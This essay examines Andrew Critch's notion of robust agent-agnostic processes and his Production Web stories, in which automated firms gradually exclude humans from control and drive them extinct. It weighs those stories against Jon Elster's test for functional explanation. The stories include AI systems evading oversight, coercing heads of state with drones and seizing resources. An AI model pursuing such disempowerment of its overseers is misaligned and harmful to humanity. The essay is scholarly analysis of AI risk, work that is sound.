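# Robust agent-agnostic processes as a causal account of multipolar AI failure

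## Critch's idea of a process that does not depend on its agents

A robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP, is a process involving many agents that tends to run its course regardless of which agents carry out which steps. The agents may be people, firms, governments or AI systems. Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, coined the term on 31 March 2021, with input from Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who has written on the political economy of machine learning. The term appeared in Critch's post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, where he told several stories in which AI technology brings about human extinction but no single person, company or machine is the cause.

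Writers on the future of AI call a scenario unipolar if it contains one AI-enabled superpower and multipolar if it contains several. A multipolar failure is a catastrophe that many AI systems and institutions produce by interacting, with none of them in charge. The better-known worry is unipolar: one very capable system acquires goals that its makers did not intend, and nobody can stop it. Much technical safety research starts from the smaller problem of getting one AI system to do what its user or owner wants. Single-agent alignment is the degree to which a system does this, and it does not determine how things go for everybody else. For example, ten fishing companies could each run software that does exactly what the company asks, and together they could still deplete the fish stock.

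Critch proposes that competitive pressure to produce could have a similar effect on all of humanity. He offers this as a causal explanation, but whether it is one depends on what keeps the pressure going. The social theorist Jon Elster argued that anyone who explains a social pattern by its effects must show the feedback that sustains it. Critch's remarks on feedback are brief and conflate two things worth separating.

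### What the ARCHES report supplied

Several parts of this idea had appeared nine months earlier in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), which examined twenty-nine research directions that might lower the risk of human extinction. *ARCHES* already used the word "agent-agnostic", but to describe the term "AI system", which it defined as any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whether the units cooperate or compete and whoever built them. The term covers a decision-making tool, an agent, a group of agents or a whole society of machines, so it can be used without first deciding which of these a given artifact is. In 2021 Critch applied the word to processes, meaning that it does not matter which agent takes which step.

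Critch and Krueger describe the relation between people and AI as delegation, and they classify cases by the number of human stakeholders, then the number of AI systems. In single/single delegation, one stakeholder hands a task to one system, while in multi/multi delegation, many stakeholders hand tasks to many systems. An institution can count as one stakeholder if it is so well organised that an AI system could model it as a single person. Single-agent alignment means success in the single/single case, and most of the technical work that people cited as relevant to catastrophic AI risk had dealt with that case.

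Their multiplicity thesis is that the single/single case will not last. Soon after somebody learns to delegate effectively to one powerful system, the number of stakeholders will grow, because outsiders will want to own the system or share control of it. Its creators may also disagree over how to use it and become separate stakeholders, particularly if they never expected to succeed and so never discussed the matter. The number of systems will grow too, because the creators have a commercial reason to sell copies and rival groups have strong reasons to replicate what they have seen.

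The thesis is about incentives and does not settle whether a world with many actors is dangerous. Critch and Krueger cite the Montreal Protocol as a hopeful precedent. Countries signed this treaty, which banned chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. Their cautionary example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the trading algorithms of competing firms interacted to produce one of the most dramatic events in the history of financial markets. They do not predict which precedent AI will follow, and argue only that it would be wise to prepare.

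Two of their risk types anticipate the 2021 post, and both depend on the term "prepotent". Critch and Krueger call an AI technology prepotent if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and if no group of humans could stop or reverse the transformation, even if its members all agreed. They call a prepotent technology "misaligned" if humanity could not survive it. This differs from the everyday complaint that a system disobeys its owner. An economy of obedient machines would be misaligned in the ARCHES sense if its combined effects left people without air to breathe.

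Type 1a covers cases in which no one development team is primarily responsible for such a technology. In Critch and Krueger's example, Group A deploys a powerful system for managing machine learning development online, but the system lacks a key cognitive ability. Around the same time, Group B releases an open-source algorithm. Group A's system learns about the algorithm and uses it to acquire the missing ability, so neither group alone built the dangerous technology. Members of both groups may even have foreseen this and continued because it was still in their own group's interest, much as countries continue to emit carbon.

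Of the risk types, Type 2b, the economic displacement of humans, comes closest to Critch's later story. People deploy autonomous corporations, perhaps out of idealism about transparency or efficiency, and these outcompete and replace human institutions. They move into mining, oil drilling and forestry and supply one another. If some set of them can sustain and expand an economy without people, humanity loses its trade leverage over them. Critch and Krueger argue that such an economy could be prepotent as a whole and would be dangerous by default. Humans survive only within narrow limits of temperature, air, water and food, whereas machines can already operate under the ocean and on Mars, so there would be no reason for an economy that served only machines to stay within those limits. Coordination among the leading corporations could save people if it amounted to something like social assistance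 and environmental protection for humans. Because no single decision-maker would have deployed the machine economy, its take-off is also a Type 1a risk.

The account of Type 2b says little about the competition that drives it. Critch and Krueger assume that autonomous corporations have outcompeted human ones, then describe the consequences. Critch's 2021 post cites Type 2b as a precursor but focuses on the competition itself.

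### A walk to a restaurant

Critch introduces RAAPs with the example of a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them is briefly distracted and wanders off, the rest keep going and he takes steps to rejoin them, which Critch calls robustness. The people at the front may also change several times. Whoever is in front takes more responsibility for choosing the path and those behind mostly follow, so the roles of leader and follower persist while different people fill them. This is agent-agnosticism, though Critch claims only that the roles are "somewhat agnostic" about who performs them.

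Robustness concerns what happens when a process is disturbed, and agent-agnosticism concerns what happens when its agents are replaced. A process can have either property without the other. A solo climber set on a summit will recover from many detours, but the climb can't continue with someone else in the climber's place. A chain letter can pass through anyone's hands, but it can still end the first time a recipient throws it away.

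Critch points out that someone who wants to keep one member of the walking group away from the restaurant may find it easier to dissuade the whole group than that one person. Similarly, aligning or shutting down a particular AI system or company may not be enough to avert a bad process, and might even be harder than changing the structure of society as a whole. He therefore treats the problem as one of mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules under which participants pursuing their own ends produce a desired result.

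The example is easier to explain than the extinction stories, though, because the walkers all want dinner. The straggler comes back because he shares the group's aim, and a replacement who was not hungry might go home. Hardly anyone in the extinction stories wants the outcome, so something other than a shared aim must bring back the agents who stray.

### The Production Web

Critch's main story, the Production Web, begins with an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing tech companies use it to build "management assistants", software that analyses a company's cash flows, workflows, communications and interpersonal dynamics and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that they can automate nearly all of their own jobs by letting the software manage their staff directly, including resolving conflicts. The tools spread quickly through almost every industry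 and sometimes replace the chief executive. Companies that do not automate their decisions heavily begin to fall behind, which puts pressure on every company to do so.

The automated companies then start trading with one another. The closer a company is to full automation, the faster it turns work around and the more deals it can handle. A small economy grows up among mostly automated firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, along with "precision manufacturing" companies whose robots can build almost anything given materials, a site, electricity and some 3D printers to get started. Together these firms form a web that can operate with no input from outside companies. One of them develops an engineering assistant that can, among other things, upgrade the management assistant. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of these companies,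 and the workers leave with very generous retirement packages.

Loosely speaking, each company is now maximising production in its own sector, but its true objectives lie in large, opaque networks of parameters that were tuned and trained for good business practice early in the boom. Humans get a great wealth of goods at very low prices. Human-managed banks are too slow for the companies, so they switch to purely digital currencies, and auditors lose the paper trail they would need to understand what the companies are doing. Board members cannot tell whether their own companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. A legal case is also hard to bring, because antitrust policy is based on consumer welfare and consumers are doing very well.

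By the time people are certain that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, the facilities are everywhere and well defended, and everyone depends on them for basic needs. The companies no longer need to appease anyone to keep producing. Arable land, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, which humans need but machines don't, gradually dwindle until humans can no longer survive.

This is version 1a, and Critch retells it three times. In 1b the original product is a coding assistant, engineers automate themselves before managers do, and the manager assistant comes later. In 1c some banks keep up by automating themselves. Regulators also resist more, demanding regular, detailed reports on what the companies spend, what business purpose the spending serves and how that purpose benefits society. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies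 boom. Stricter countries do the same or become less significant. When people ask their governments to shut the web down, the governments can't find a way to do it without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

Version 1d reaches the same ending in only a couple of years. A company called CoinMart releases automated bargaining software to promote its new digital currency, and developers use it to build decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), programs that broker deals and take a cut through self-executing contracts. Dozens of DAOs exist by day 60, and by day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company. They give away houses, reaching 100,000 a day by the end of the first year, and give homeowners cars and yachts to head off support for regulation. In the second year, three of the DAOs begin covering the Earth's surface with factories that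 build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day until its resources run out.

In Critch's account, the progression is always toward more automation, less human control, and eventually human extinction. It does not matter how or when banks and governments fall behind in tracking the companies, as long as they eventually do.

The variations are stories, and they end the same way because Critch wrote them that way. He argues for a common process behind them by suggesting that if readers find the stories not too hard to imagine, it is probably because the market forces in the background look realistic. This is a fair way to introduce a hypothesis, but it is weak evidence for one.

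The variations are also narrower than the phrase "agent-agnostic" suggests. Critch changes the order in which jobs are automated and moves tasks among banks, regulators and firms. But in every version the companies run on opaque parameters tuned for productive business, so he never includes agents with different goals. In version 1d, the agents' own plotting also causes a good deal of what happens. Some of its DAOs run anonymous news sites and leak true information to weaken companies' bargaining positions, and lethal drones visit heads of state to encourage them to give up their nuclear weapons. A reader could explain much of 1d by the DAOs' goals, with competitive pressure as little more than the setting.

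### One "control loop", two kinds of feedback

Critch writes that a robust agent-agnostic process probably has "a control loop of some kind that keeps it functioning". He adds that "resilient" may be a better word than "robust". In the Production Web, he takes the loop to be competitive pressure, which keeps the world "on track" in producing faster and more powerful methods of production and eliminating slower ones, including humans. Someone who has identified the loop can predict a broad feature of the future, such as machines replacing people, without knowing the order of events, and may also have found a good place to intervene.

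For readers who want to see a RAAP as an agent, Critch sketches an informal definition in which its boundary would cut across the boundaries of the agents that host it, and it would tend to keep functioning when somebody interferes with one of them. He recommends against using this definition because it would bring "more confusion than it's worth". His advice seems right, and following it means he cannot say that the process persists because it wants to, so he has to explain its persistence by the loop alone.

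Feedback is a causal chain in which an effect acts back on its cause, and it can be correcting or reinforcing. Correcting feedback pushes a system back towards its earlier state or path. Suppose a walker falls 50 metres behind and then closes a fifth of the remaining gap every minute, so that the gap shrinks to 40 metres, then 32, then about 26. If *k* is the fraction closed in each step, the next gap is (1 − *k*) times the present one, and for any *k* between 0 and 1 it shrinks towards zero. Reinforcing feedback enlarges a change. The multiplier is (1 + *k*), so with the same *k* a lead of 50 metres would grow to 60, then 72, then about 86.

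The walkers are a case of correcting feedback, whereas automation in the Production Web reinforces itself. When one company automates and gets faster, its rivals have to automate to keep up. As more companies automate, more business goes to those that can match their speed, so the next company has more to gain from automating. Nothing in this process restores an earlier state, and each round takes the economy further from where it started.

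Critch's "control loop" covers both correcting and reinforcing feedback. Correcting feedback makes a process "robust" in the plain sense that it recovers from disturbances. Reinforcing feedback doesn't guarantee this, because it magnifies any change, and an early change may be in the opposite direction. If only a few companies have automated and some of them give it up, the others have fewer fast partners and less reason to continue. Once nearly all of them have automated, a single defector has little effect. Such a process could be easy to stop at the beginning and nearly impossible to stop later, which is not how a group of hungry people behaves.

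The two kinds can also work together, and on the most charitable reading of the Production Web they do so at different levels. A company that slows down to keep its human staff loses business, then either speeds up again or closes, and either way the pace of the economy recovers. Much the same happens to the strict countries in version 1c. Meanwhile, the pace itself keeps rising, because each company's gain in speed becomes the standard that the rest must meet. Critch does not set it out like this, but his remark about keeping the world on track fits the treatment of laggards, and his progression from less automation to more requires the pace to rise. The restaurant example differs in that the straggler rejoins the group, whereas a slow company may close and leave its market to others. The economy can then recover its pace through selection, a change in which firms exist, even if no firm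 changes course.

Critch's other examples are also mixed. He thinks AI companies that race to the bottom on safety standards form a RAAP, since a company that tries to keep its standards falls behind. He thinks the same of engineers who build tightly coupled systems, in which trouble in one part spreads quickly to the rest. The feedback there is reinforcing, because each tight coupling often needs further ones to patch its problems. High-reliability organizations, which manage hazardous operations for decades without serious accidents, are another example, and their control loops are presumably corrective. He also lists deterrence between armed states. He would welcome some RAAPs, and he reads Clark and Hadfield's proposal for market-like competition among AI regulators as an attempt to start one that would protect society.

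### Roles and market structure

Gilbert, commenting under the post as tkgilbert, used "agent-agnostic" in a slightly different sense, to describe settings in which roles, such as producer and consumer in a market, explain the major decisions better than particular agents do. In his view, what individual firms may do is not enough to explain multipolar failure. The relevant questions are whether there are monopolies, where regulation fits in, whether the regulated industry is likely to capture its regulator, and whether unions exist.

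Critch's definition concerns what would happen if other agents took the steps, while Gilbert's concerns which description explains more. The two will often agree, but Gilbert's makes it clearer what must stay fixed while the agents change. If one monopolist replaces another, the same decisions may well follow, but they may not if the monopoly is broken up or the workforce organises. So a process could be independent of which agents carry it out and still be quite sensitive to the rules they act under. Critch needs this to be possible if mechanism design is to be of any use.

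Gilbert expects particular forms of market failure to be the most likely route to multipolar failure, and these might call for new grounds for antitrust action against AI firms. The existing grounds fall short in Critch's story because low prices make it hard to show that anybody has been harmed. Gilbert also writes of "path-dependent behaviors", meaning behaviour that depends on what happened early on. Path dependence fits naturally with reinforcing feedback but less well with a process that arrives at the same place whatever happens along the way, and neither Gilbert nor Critch says how the two ideas fit together.

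### The story in 2023 and 2024

Critch and Russell (2023) brought the Production Web to a more academic audience in *TASRA*, which sorts the large-scale risks of AI by accountability: whose actions lead to the harm, whether those actors are unified, and whether they act deliberately. The story illustrates their Type 1, "diffusion of responsibility", in which no one is uniquely accountable for creating or using the technology. *TASRA* uses neither "RAAP" nor "control loop". Its "closed loop" of production and consumption is a different idea, meaning that the companies supply one another with everything they need. That would explain how the web could survive without people, but explaining why companies go on automating until the web exists still requires a feedback loop.

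They come closer to one in the four-step analysis that follows the story. First, AI technology spreads while it helps its users. Second, competitive pressure leads institutions to hand over control gradually, because internal automation makes them faster and because they can close deals more quickly by preferring other fully automated companies as partners. Third, people fail to agree on when and how much to slow down. Fourth, once the web of companies is closed, the companies have no incentive from production or consumption to protect human well-being, and they eventually do harm. The preference for automated partners is the most explicit reinforcing feedback in any version, since every company that automates makes automation more valuable to the others.

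Critch and Russell trace a loop more fully in their other Type 1 story. Employers use a public algorithm to check whether an applicant is likely to be arrested within the next year. Innocent people who resemble past offenders cannot find work, and some of them steal to meet basic needs. The police use the same algorithm, which directs them to the unemployed. News of the arrests reaches the algorithm, and the people arrested find it even harder to get a job. The story describes each step, so readers can check how one leads to the next. The Production Web story covers the corresponding step in a single sentence, about idealistic companies that keep their human workers and fall behind because they cannot match their competitors' prices.

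The retelling differs from the original in two other ways that matter for the causal question. First, the companies' objectives are now a blend of profitability, size, market share and social status, which the software learned by emulating human business leaders. The machines' goals therefore seem less like an alien drive to produce and more like the goals of the people they replaced. Second, the ending is more open. Humanity must decide when and how to stop the web physically. At best it manages a shutdown but suffers decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine; at worst it fights a war with the automated companies or perishes before it can organise a defence. A web that people could still switch off if they all agreed is not prepotent by the ARCHES definition, so the obstacle to stopping it has shifted, at least in part, from the strength of the machines to the difficulty of getting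 humans to agree.

Critch (2024), in *My Theory of Change for Working in AI Healthtech*, returns to the idea under the name "industrial dehumanization". He puts the chance that humanity will not survive the development of AI at around 85%. He attributes about 35 percentage points of this to losing control of one of the first artificial general intelligence systems, and the other 50 to a gradual surrender of the Earth to such systems afterwards, most probably as automated industries come to sustain an economy without humans. He also expects extinction because some people will accept it, a reason absent from the 2021 post. He expects between 1% and 10% of humans to willingly tolerate the dehumanization of the economy, and to gain power from doing so until AI systems replace them as well. He calls this attitude successionism, and reports from conversations with hundreds of colleagues that more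 than 1% of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10%, seem to hold it.

If the process depends on a minority who do not mind human extinction, it matters a good deal who the agents are, which fits poorly with the original idea that the process does not depend on its agents. Critch could reply that competition would bring such people to power wherever they started out. The explanation would then depend on selection, and would need evidence that competition favours them.

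## Elster's test for explaining something by its effects

People often explain a practice by what it achieves. They might say that companies automate because automated companies grow, or that a society keeps its religion because religion holds the society together. Such an account is a functional explanation if it treats a benefit of the practice as the reason the practice exists or persists. But growth comes after automation, so it cannot have caused the automation that produced it. Elster, who was then writing mainly about Marxism, thought social scientists could solve this problem but seldom bothered to.

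### The five conditions

Elster (1982), in *Marxism, Functionalism, and Game Theory*, separated three claims. The mildest is that a practice often benefits the dominant economic or political structure without its participants intending this or the beneficiaries tracing the benefit to the practice. A blog post that quotes his definition, *"Marxism, Functionalism and Game Theory" by Jon Elster* (2012), rightly calls this claim uncontentious. A bolder claim is that these effects explain why the practice exists. The boldest is that every practice has effects of this kind. Elster complained that Marxists moved from the mildest claim to the bolder ones without noticing that the move needed an argument.

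In *Explaining Technical Change* (1983) he set out what the argument would have to establish. The function Y that a pattern X serves for a group Z explains X only if:

- Y is an effect of X;
- Y benefits Z;
- the people who produce X do not intend Y;
- the members of Z do not recognise Y, or at least do not recognise that X causes it;
- Y maintains X through a causal feedback loop that passes through Z.

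Suppose villagers cook their maize with lime because they like the taste, and the lime happens to protect them from a vitamin deficiency. Households that follow the recipe stay healthier and raise more children, who learn the recipe from them. The health benefit helps keep the recipe in use, although nobody in the village knows about it. If the villagers knew about the benefit and used lime for that reason, their knowledge would explain the practice, and no functional explanation would be needed. The conditions about intention and recognition distinguish these two cases.

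The feedback loop removes the problem about time. Today's health cannot have caused yesterday's cooking, but it can contribute to tomorrow's. Elster returned to this in an essay for Roemer's *Analytical Marxism* (1986), where he pointed out that this kind of explanation has to be of a pattern of behaviour, not a single event. An event that happens only once has no later instances for its effects to sustain.

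### Why biology passes and most social science does not

Biologists often explain traits by their effects, and natural selection justifies this. *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes* (Pettit, 2000) describes how such an explanation works. A mutation gives some animals a trait such as echolocation. Because the trait helps them find food, they leave more offspring than their competitors, and the trait becomes more common. The animals need not understand any of this. A biologist also doesn't have to reconstruct the ancestry of every bat before saying what echolocation is for, since the theory of natural selection gives a general reason to expect a feedback loop in which the trait's effects make it more common.

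Elster thought that social science had no equivalent. He granted that institutions, like organisms, adapt to changing surroundings. But social surroundings usually change so fast relative to the speed at which institutions adapt that the two rarely come close to equilibrium. Blind adaptation also can't anticipate changes, because it responds only to current conditions. Elster was doubtful even about competition among firms, the closest social parallel to natural selection.

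The blog post objects that the theory of memes, on which ideas and habits spread by copying much as genes do, supplies the missing parallel to natural selection. That seems too quick, because people copy habits for many reasons. To explain a habit by its benefits, one would have to show that people copy it more where it brings those benefits. Elster's point allows that social selection may occur in individual cases, but nobody can assume it without evidence.

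### Machines that save labour

One explanation that Elster thought failed the test is about automation. When labour becomes more expensive relative to capital, new inventions tend to save labour. Marxists explained this tendency by how it benefits capitalists. Inventions that save labour reduce the demand for workers, which holds wages down.

The benefit may well be real, but Elster objected that capital is not "a collective actor with eyes that see and hands that move". The word is shorthand for many separate capitalists, and nobody had suggested that they met and decided which way invention should go. The Marxist explanation rested on the assumption that the needs of capital tend to get satisfied somehow. This leaves out the needs that go unsatisfied, and it gives no way to tell an accidental benefit from one that explains what produced it.

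Elster also had doubts about the usual alternative, that each firm looks for labour-saving inventions because its own wage bill has gone up. The economist W. E. G. Salter had shown that a rise in wages gives a firm reason to use more machines and fewer workers within its existing technique, but that once it has done this, it gains as much from a new technique that saves a pound on capital as from one that saves a pound on labour.

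Another economist, William Fellner, tried to repair the argument by supposing that firms expect wages to go on rising. Elster asked why they would. If the other firms do not mechanise, wages will keep going up and it pays to direct research towards saving labour. If the others do mechanise, wages will stop rising and the extra cost of directing the research is wasted. Each firm therefore does best by doing the opposite of the rest, and rationality alone does not determine what any of them will do. (In the Production Web it is the other way round, since a firm has more to gain from automating when its partners have automated.)

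Elster ended up explaining the pattern by ordinary causes. Technical progress may be unbiased but happen to be faster among techniques that use a lot of machinery, and high wages may push firms towards those techniques, as the economic historian Paul David proposed. Or managers may pay more attention to whatever has recently become expensive. Neither explanation requires any person or class to benefit from the overall pattern.

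### Starting from individuals

These objections stem from methodological individualism, the view that a satisfactory explanation of a social fact must ultimately rest on what individual people do, want and believe. The economist Joseph Schumpeter coined the phrase in 1908 for a doctrine that owes most to Max Weber. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism*, the doctrine set off controversy in the 1950s over the work of Friedrich von Hayek and Karl Popper, and again in the 1980s over Elster's. It is a doctrine about explanation and does not imply that people are selfish. Elster thought that critics who confused the doctrine with a belief in selfishness had a poor argument.

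Elster preferred to start with intentional explanation, which explains an action by what the agent wanted and believed. When the result depends on what several agents do, he turned to game theory, the mathematical study of such choices. His standard example was a strike. Each worker would most like to work while the others strike, because he then shares in any gain without losing pay. His second choice is that everyone strikes, his third is that no one does, and his last is to strike alone. He is therefore better off working whatever the others do. If all the workers reason this way, no one strikes, although each would have preferred a general strike to none.

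This matters for Critch because the argument explains a result that no one wanted without assuming that the result served anybody. Elster listed several limits to it. Game theory takes people's desires as given, some games have no determinate solution, and not every group chooses as a rational person would. A firm's decisions may come out of internal bargaining, and many students of politics would presume that collective decisions are not rational.

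In *Marxism and Methodological Individualism*, the Marxists Levine, Sober and Wright agreed with Elster that Marxists should use the same methods as any good scientist, but denied that this requires reducing every social explanation to facts about individuals. One can accept their view and still want to know how a social pattern works through the people in it. Elster's demand for a feedback loop doesn't depend on such a reduction, since a loop may run through firms or markets as well as individual minds.

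### Cohen's reply

The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978) that Marxism cannot do without functional explanation. He agreed that many Marxists used it carelessly, and he warned against this as sharply as Elster did. In his example, ten communities are close to collapse because they have no religion. A prophet visits them all, but only one community takes up his teaching, and only that one survives. Its members did need a religion, but they adopted this one because they liked the prophet's looks, so the need does not explain why they adopted it.

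Cohen and Elster disagreed about whether one may explain something by its effects before finding the mechanism. Cohen's example was an industry in which factories get larger and large factories have lower costs. If factories grow whenever growth would cut costs, and only then, it is reasonable to conclude that they grow because it would cut costs. A child who knows nothing about friction or oxygen can still know that a match lit because somebody struck it. Similarly, someone who knows no genetics but sees one insect species after another become resistant to pesticides may rightly conclude that the resistance is there because it protects the insects.

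On this view, a general law supports the explanation, much as one supports an ordinary causal explanation. The law has an unusual form, in which A occurs whenever it would bring about B. This view also solves the problem about time differently from Elster's loop. The factory grows because, even before it did, the industry was one in which larger factories would be cheaper to run, so the later fall in costs doesn't have to cause the earlier growth.

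Elster replied that such a law may rest on a mere correlation. He took an example from the historian Paul Veyne. In classical antiquity, subjects resigned themselves to their rulers exactly where this was useful to the rulers, in very unequal societies. Under moderate inequality, people did not resign themselves, but they would not have revolted either, so the rulers had less need of resignation. The law "whenever resignation would be useful to the rulers, it occurs" therefore holds, but the usefulness of resignation does not explain why it occurs, because severe inequality causes both the resignation and its usefulness.

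A law can mislead even if it is not a coincidence. Suppose the rulers would have manipulated their subjects into submission wherever they had to. Submission would then be certain wherever it was useful, but manipulation would not explain it where the subjects had already submitted of their own accord.

By 1986 Elster found Cohen's proposal hard to fault in principle, and he retracted his earlier view that only a causal mechanism could improve a functional explanation. For example, upward mobility might make a society prosperous, and prosperity might make the regime look legitimate and open up good positions, so that people try to rise and succeed. A researcher who knows only that mobility occurs wherever it would increase prosperity can improve the explanation by adding the links to legitimacy and opportunity, without having traced the whole loop. Still, the explanation becomes causal once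 the loop is complete, so Elster regarded the functional version as second best. He thought that, in practice, looking for the complete loop was the only sensible way to do research.

Elster's practical objections count for more against Critch than they did against Marx. Elster complained that the rise of capitalism was apparently the only instance of the law that Marxists used to explain it. Human extinction would also be a single case, and nobody would be left to record it. Researchers could, however, compare automation across many industries to see whether firms automate where it would help them grow and not elsewhere. Even if they found this pattern, it might mislead them, because a company with plenty of cash can afford both new software and expansion.

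### Pettit's standby loop

Philip Pettit, a philosopher sympathetic to both functional and rational-choice explanation, calls Elster's problem the "empty black box". People say that religious rituals exist because they promote solidarity, or that peacemaking ceremonies exist because they calm hostile feelings, without giving a mechanism that connects the benefit to the practice. Pettit accepts that in most cases there was no process of selection.

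He then points out that rational-choice theorists have the same problem. They explain behaviour outside the market by self-interest, but people in ordinary life seem to act on loyalty, fairness, friendship or what others expect of them. Appealing to a friend's personal advantage might even insult them. If self-interest does not move people, it is hard to see how it can explain what they do.

Pettit's solution is to use self-interest to explain why a pattern is resilient, meaning that it would survive a disturbance. Self-interest can explain this even if it doesn't explain why the pattern arose or what keeps it going from day to day. A shopkeeper may be honest out of habit and decency and never think of profit. Self-interest plays no part in her honesty while honesty pays, but if being honest began to ruin her, she would notice and reconsider.

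Benefits can act as a backup in the same way, which is called virtual selection. Suppose hospital staff hold a short meeting every morning simply because they always have, and the meeting also prevents mistakes. Habit is enough to keep the meeting going on an ordinary morning, but if people stopped coming, mistakes would increase and somebody would revive it. The benefit makes the practice secure, so an explanation of this sort needs only a feedback loop that would start if the practice faded.

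The most direct objection is that Pettit's theory doesn't answer Elster's question, because explaining why a practice would come back doesn't explain why it exists. Pettit doesn't claim that it does. He uses rules to explain why social regularities persist, and self-interest to explain why they are resilient. Hindriks (2021), in *Rules, Equilibria and Virtual Control*, argues that the evidence doesn't support so neat a split, and prefers a theory in which rules and incentives work together and which can also account for fragile institutions.

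A further difficulty, and I think the most serious, is showing that the hospital meeting would come back. Anyone who claims this must assume either that someone would notice the mistakes and connect them with the missing meeting, or that some process closes hospitals without meetings. Either one is a mechanism, and the claim is only as good as the evidence for it. Under virtual selection, the loop need not be running all the time, but one must still show that it exists.

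Pettit's idea suits Critch better than it suits most functionalists, because what Critch calls robustness is largely resilience. The best evidence for this resilience would come from disturbances, such as firms reversing their automation or countries slowing it down. If neighbouring firms made up for the lost automation every time, that would be a reason to believe in a standby loop. Undisturbed progress towards automation would be poor evidence for one.

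### One firm in the Production Web

What X, Y and Z stand for in the Production Web depends on whether the test is applied to a single firm or to the fate of humanity. For a firm, X is automation, Y is faster growth and Z is the firm. In the story, automation does make companies grow faster, and they benefit. The first difficulty is the requirement that nobody intends the benefit.

Companies without the management software visibly fall behind, so boards would almost certainly see that automation helps companies grow. If they automate for that reason, the explanation is intentional and the test for functional explanations does not apply. Elster preferred intentional explanations, so this does not count against the story. But it does make the agents matter, because boards that did not want growth, or did not believe automation would bring it, would behave differently.

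The case is different if the boards do not foresee the gain. In Cohen's factory example, some firms enlarge their plants for prestige, others to ease tension among their managers, and others without planning to. None knows that large plants are cheaper, but competition removes the firms with small ones. Companies might likewise automate because it is fashionable, or because the chief executive is tired of settling quarrels, and the automated ones might then take over the market. Here the growth does help explain why automation is common, provided that the selection takes place. One would have to show that automated firms grow or survive better because they are automated, and that this raises their share of all firms.

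As Cohen noted, however, it explains the make-up of the industry, not the decision of any one firm. The same is true of his ten communities. One community took up religion because it liked a prophet's looks, but every surviving community has a religion because those without one perished. Z therefore has to be the population of firms, since the loop passes through the population.

If boards foresee the gain, Critch can explain automation by what they want, but that explanation relies on facts about the boards. To avoid relying on such facts, he has to show selection. Only selection would give the same result if the boards had different reasons, so it fits "agent-agnostic" much better. Foresight and selection can also work in sequence. Cohen allowed for unplanned drift that competition keeps in check, followed by deliberate effort once people notice the benefit. Much real automation may happen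 this way, or in the opposite order, with boards that begin for good reasons and continue because they no longer know how to run the company without the software.

What the board foresaw matters less when software runs the company. The training that gave the software its objectives does contain a feedback loop, because the trainer keeps the settings that work and changes those that don't. This is closer to dog breeding than to natural selection, because the trainer wants the result, though they may not know which settings produce it. The feedback loop could explain why the software favours production at the outset, but the story provides no separate evidence on whether competition later maintains that tendency.

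### The exclusion of humans

For the whole outcome, X is the exclusion of humans from decisions and, eventually, their extinction. Keeping people out of decisions is a pattern that firms repeat every day, and its effects today can influence what firms do tomorrow. But extinction happens only once, so under Elster's rule it can't have a functional explanation, whoever benefits from it.

Even for the daily pattern, it is hard to say who Z is. Humanity as a whole gains cheap goods for a while and then loses everything. The minority who gain power by tolerating the change benefit only until AI systems replace them too, so their benefit can't maintain the pattern to the end. The remaining candidates are the companies. A single company gains from leaving out its own slow human managers, but it may well lose if every other company stops employing people, since unemployed people buy less. The companies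 avoid this loss only when they can survive by trading with one another.

If Z is the machine economy, Elster's objection to the Marxist account of labour-saving inventions would apply unchanged, because an economy, like capital, cannot perceive or act. Even a real gain for the economy as a whole would explain the exclusion of humans only if the gain made individual companies exclude more of them.

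The surviving companies might also be bystanders who benefited from events they did not cause. Elster made this distinction when he discussed an 1870 letter in which Marx described the hatred between English and Irish workers. The hatred kept the English working class weak, which benefited the capitalists, and Marx concluded that the ruling classes kept it alive artificially. Elster thought it more likely that English workers, dominated themselves, found relief in having somebody to look down on. The capitalists profited from the prejudice and may have encouraged it, but he did not think they could have created it. Similarly, machines might take over the land and water that humans no longer use, but this would not explain why humans lost them.

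### Whether the claim is functional at all

Perhaps Critch never meant to offer a functional explanation. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he describes in two ways what would have gone wrong if the Production Web came true. In the agent-focused version, many agents together destroyed humanity, each playing a significant part but none primarily responsible. In the agent-agnostic version, competitive pressure to increase production led to processes that gradually excluded humans from control and then from existence. He considers the two compatible, much like chemical and biological descriptions of the body, but they suggest different remedies. The first suggests giving all the agents strong preferences against the marginalisation of humans, and the second suggests reducing the pressure and introducing more cooperative ways of doing business.

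Neither version is functional in form. In both of them earlier causes have later effects, and nobody's gain from human extinction comes into it.

Some of Critch's other remarks do sound functional. He writes that the pressure doesn't "care" whether companies automate management or engineering first, provided that both jobs eventually become automated "so they can be executed faster". Taken literally, "so" gives a purpose. But Critch puts "care" in quotation marks, and the sentence is easy to rewrite as an ordinary causal claim about incentives. Companies lose business when any step is slow, so they have a reason to speed up all of them.

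On that reading, most of Elster's conditions no longer apply. Critch need not find a group that benefits from the exclusion of humans, or show that nobody intended or recognised the benefit, but he still needs the feedback loop. Elster treated functional explanations as one kind of consequence explanation, a wider class of explanations that account for social facts by their actual consequences, whether or not those consequences are good for anyone. A bank run sustains itself in this way, even though hardly anybody gains. Withdrawals weaken the bank, which frightens the remaining customers into withdrawing their money too.

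Some causal claims about pressure don't require a feedback loop. A rising sea gives every coastal town a reason to build a wall, whoever is mayor, and this explanation doesn't depend on walls making the sea rise. But in the Production Web, companies create the competitive pressure themselves by automating, and it would ease if they stopped. So Critch has to show how automation by some firms renews the pressure on the others, and why this continues after the firms that started it have closed or changed their minds.

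## Whether a process can be the cause when the agents are interchangeable

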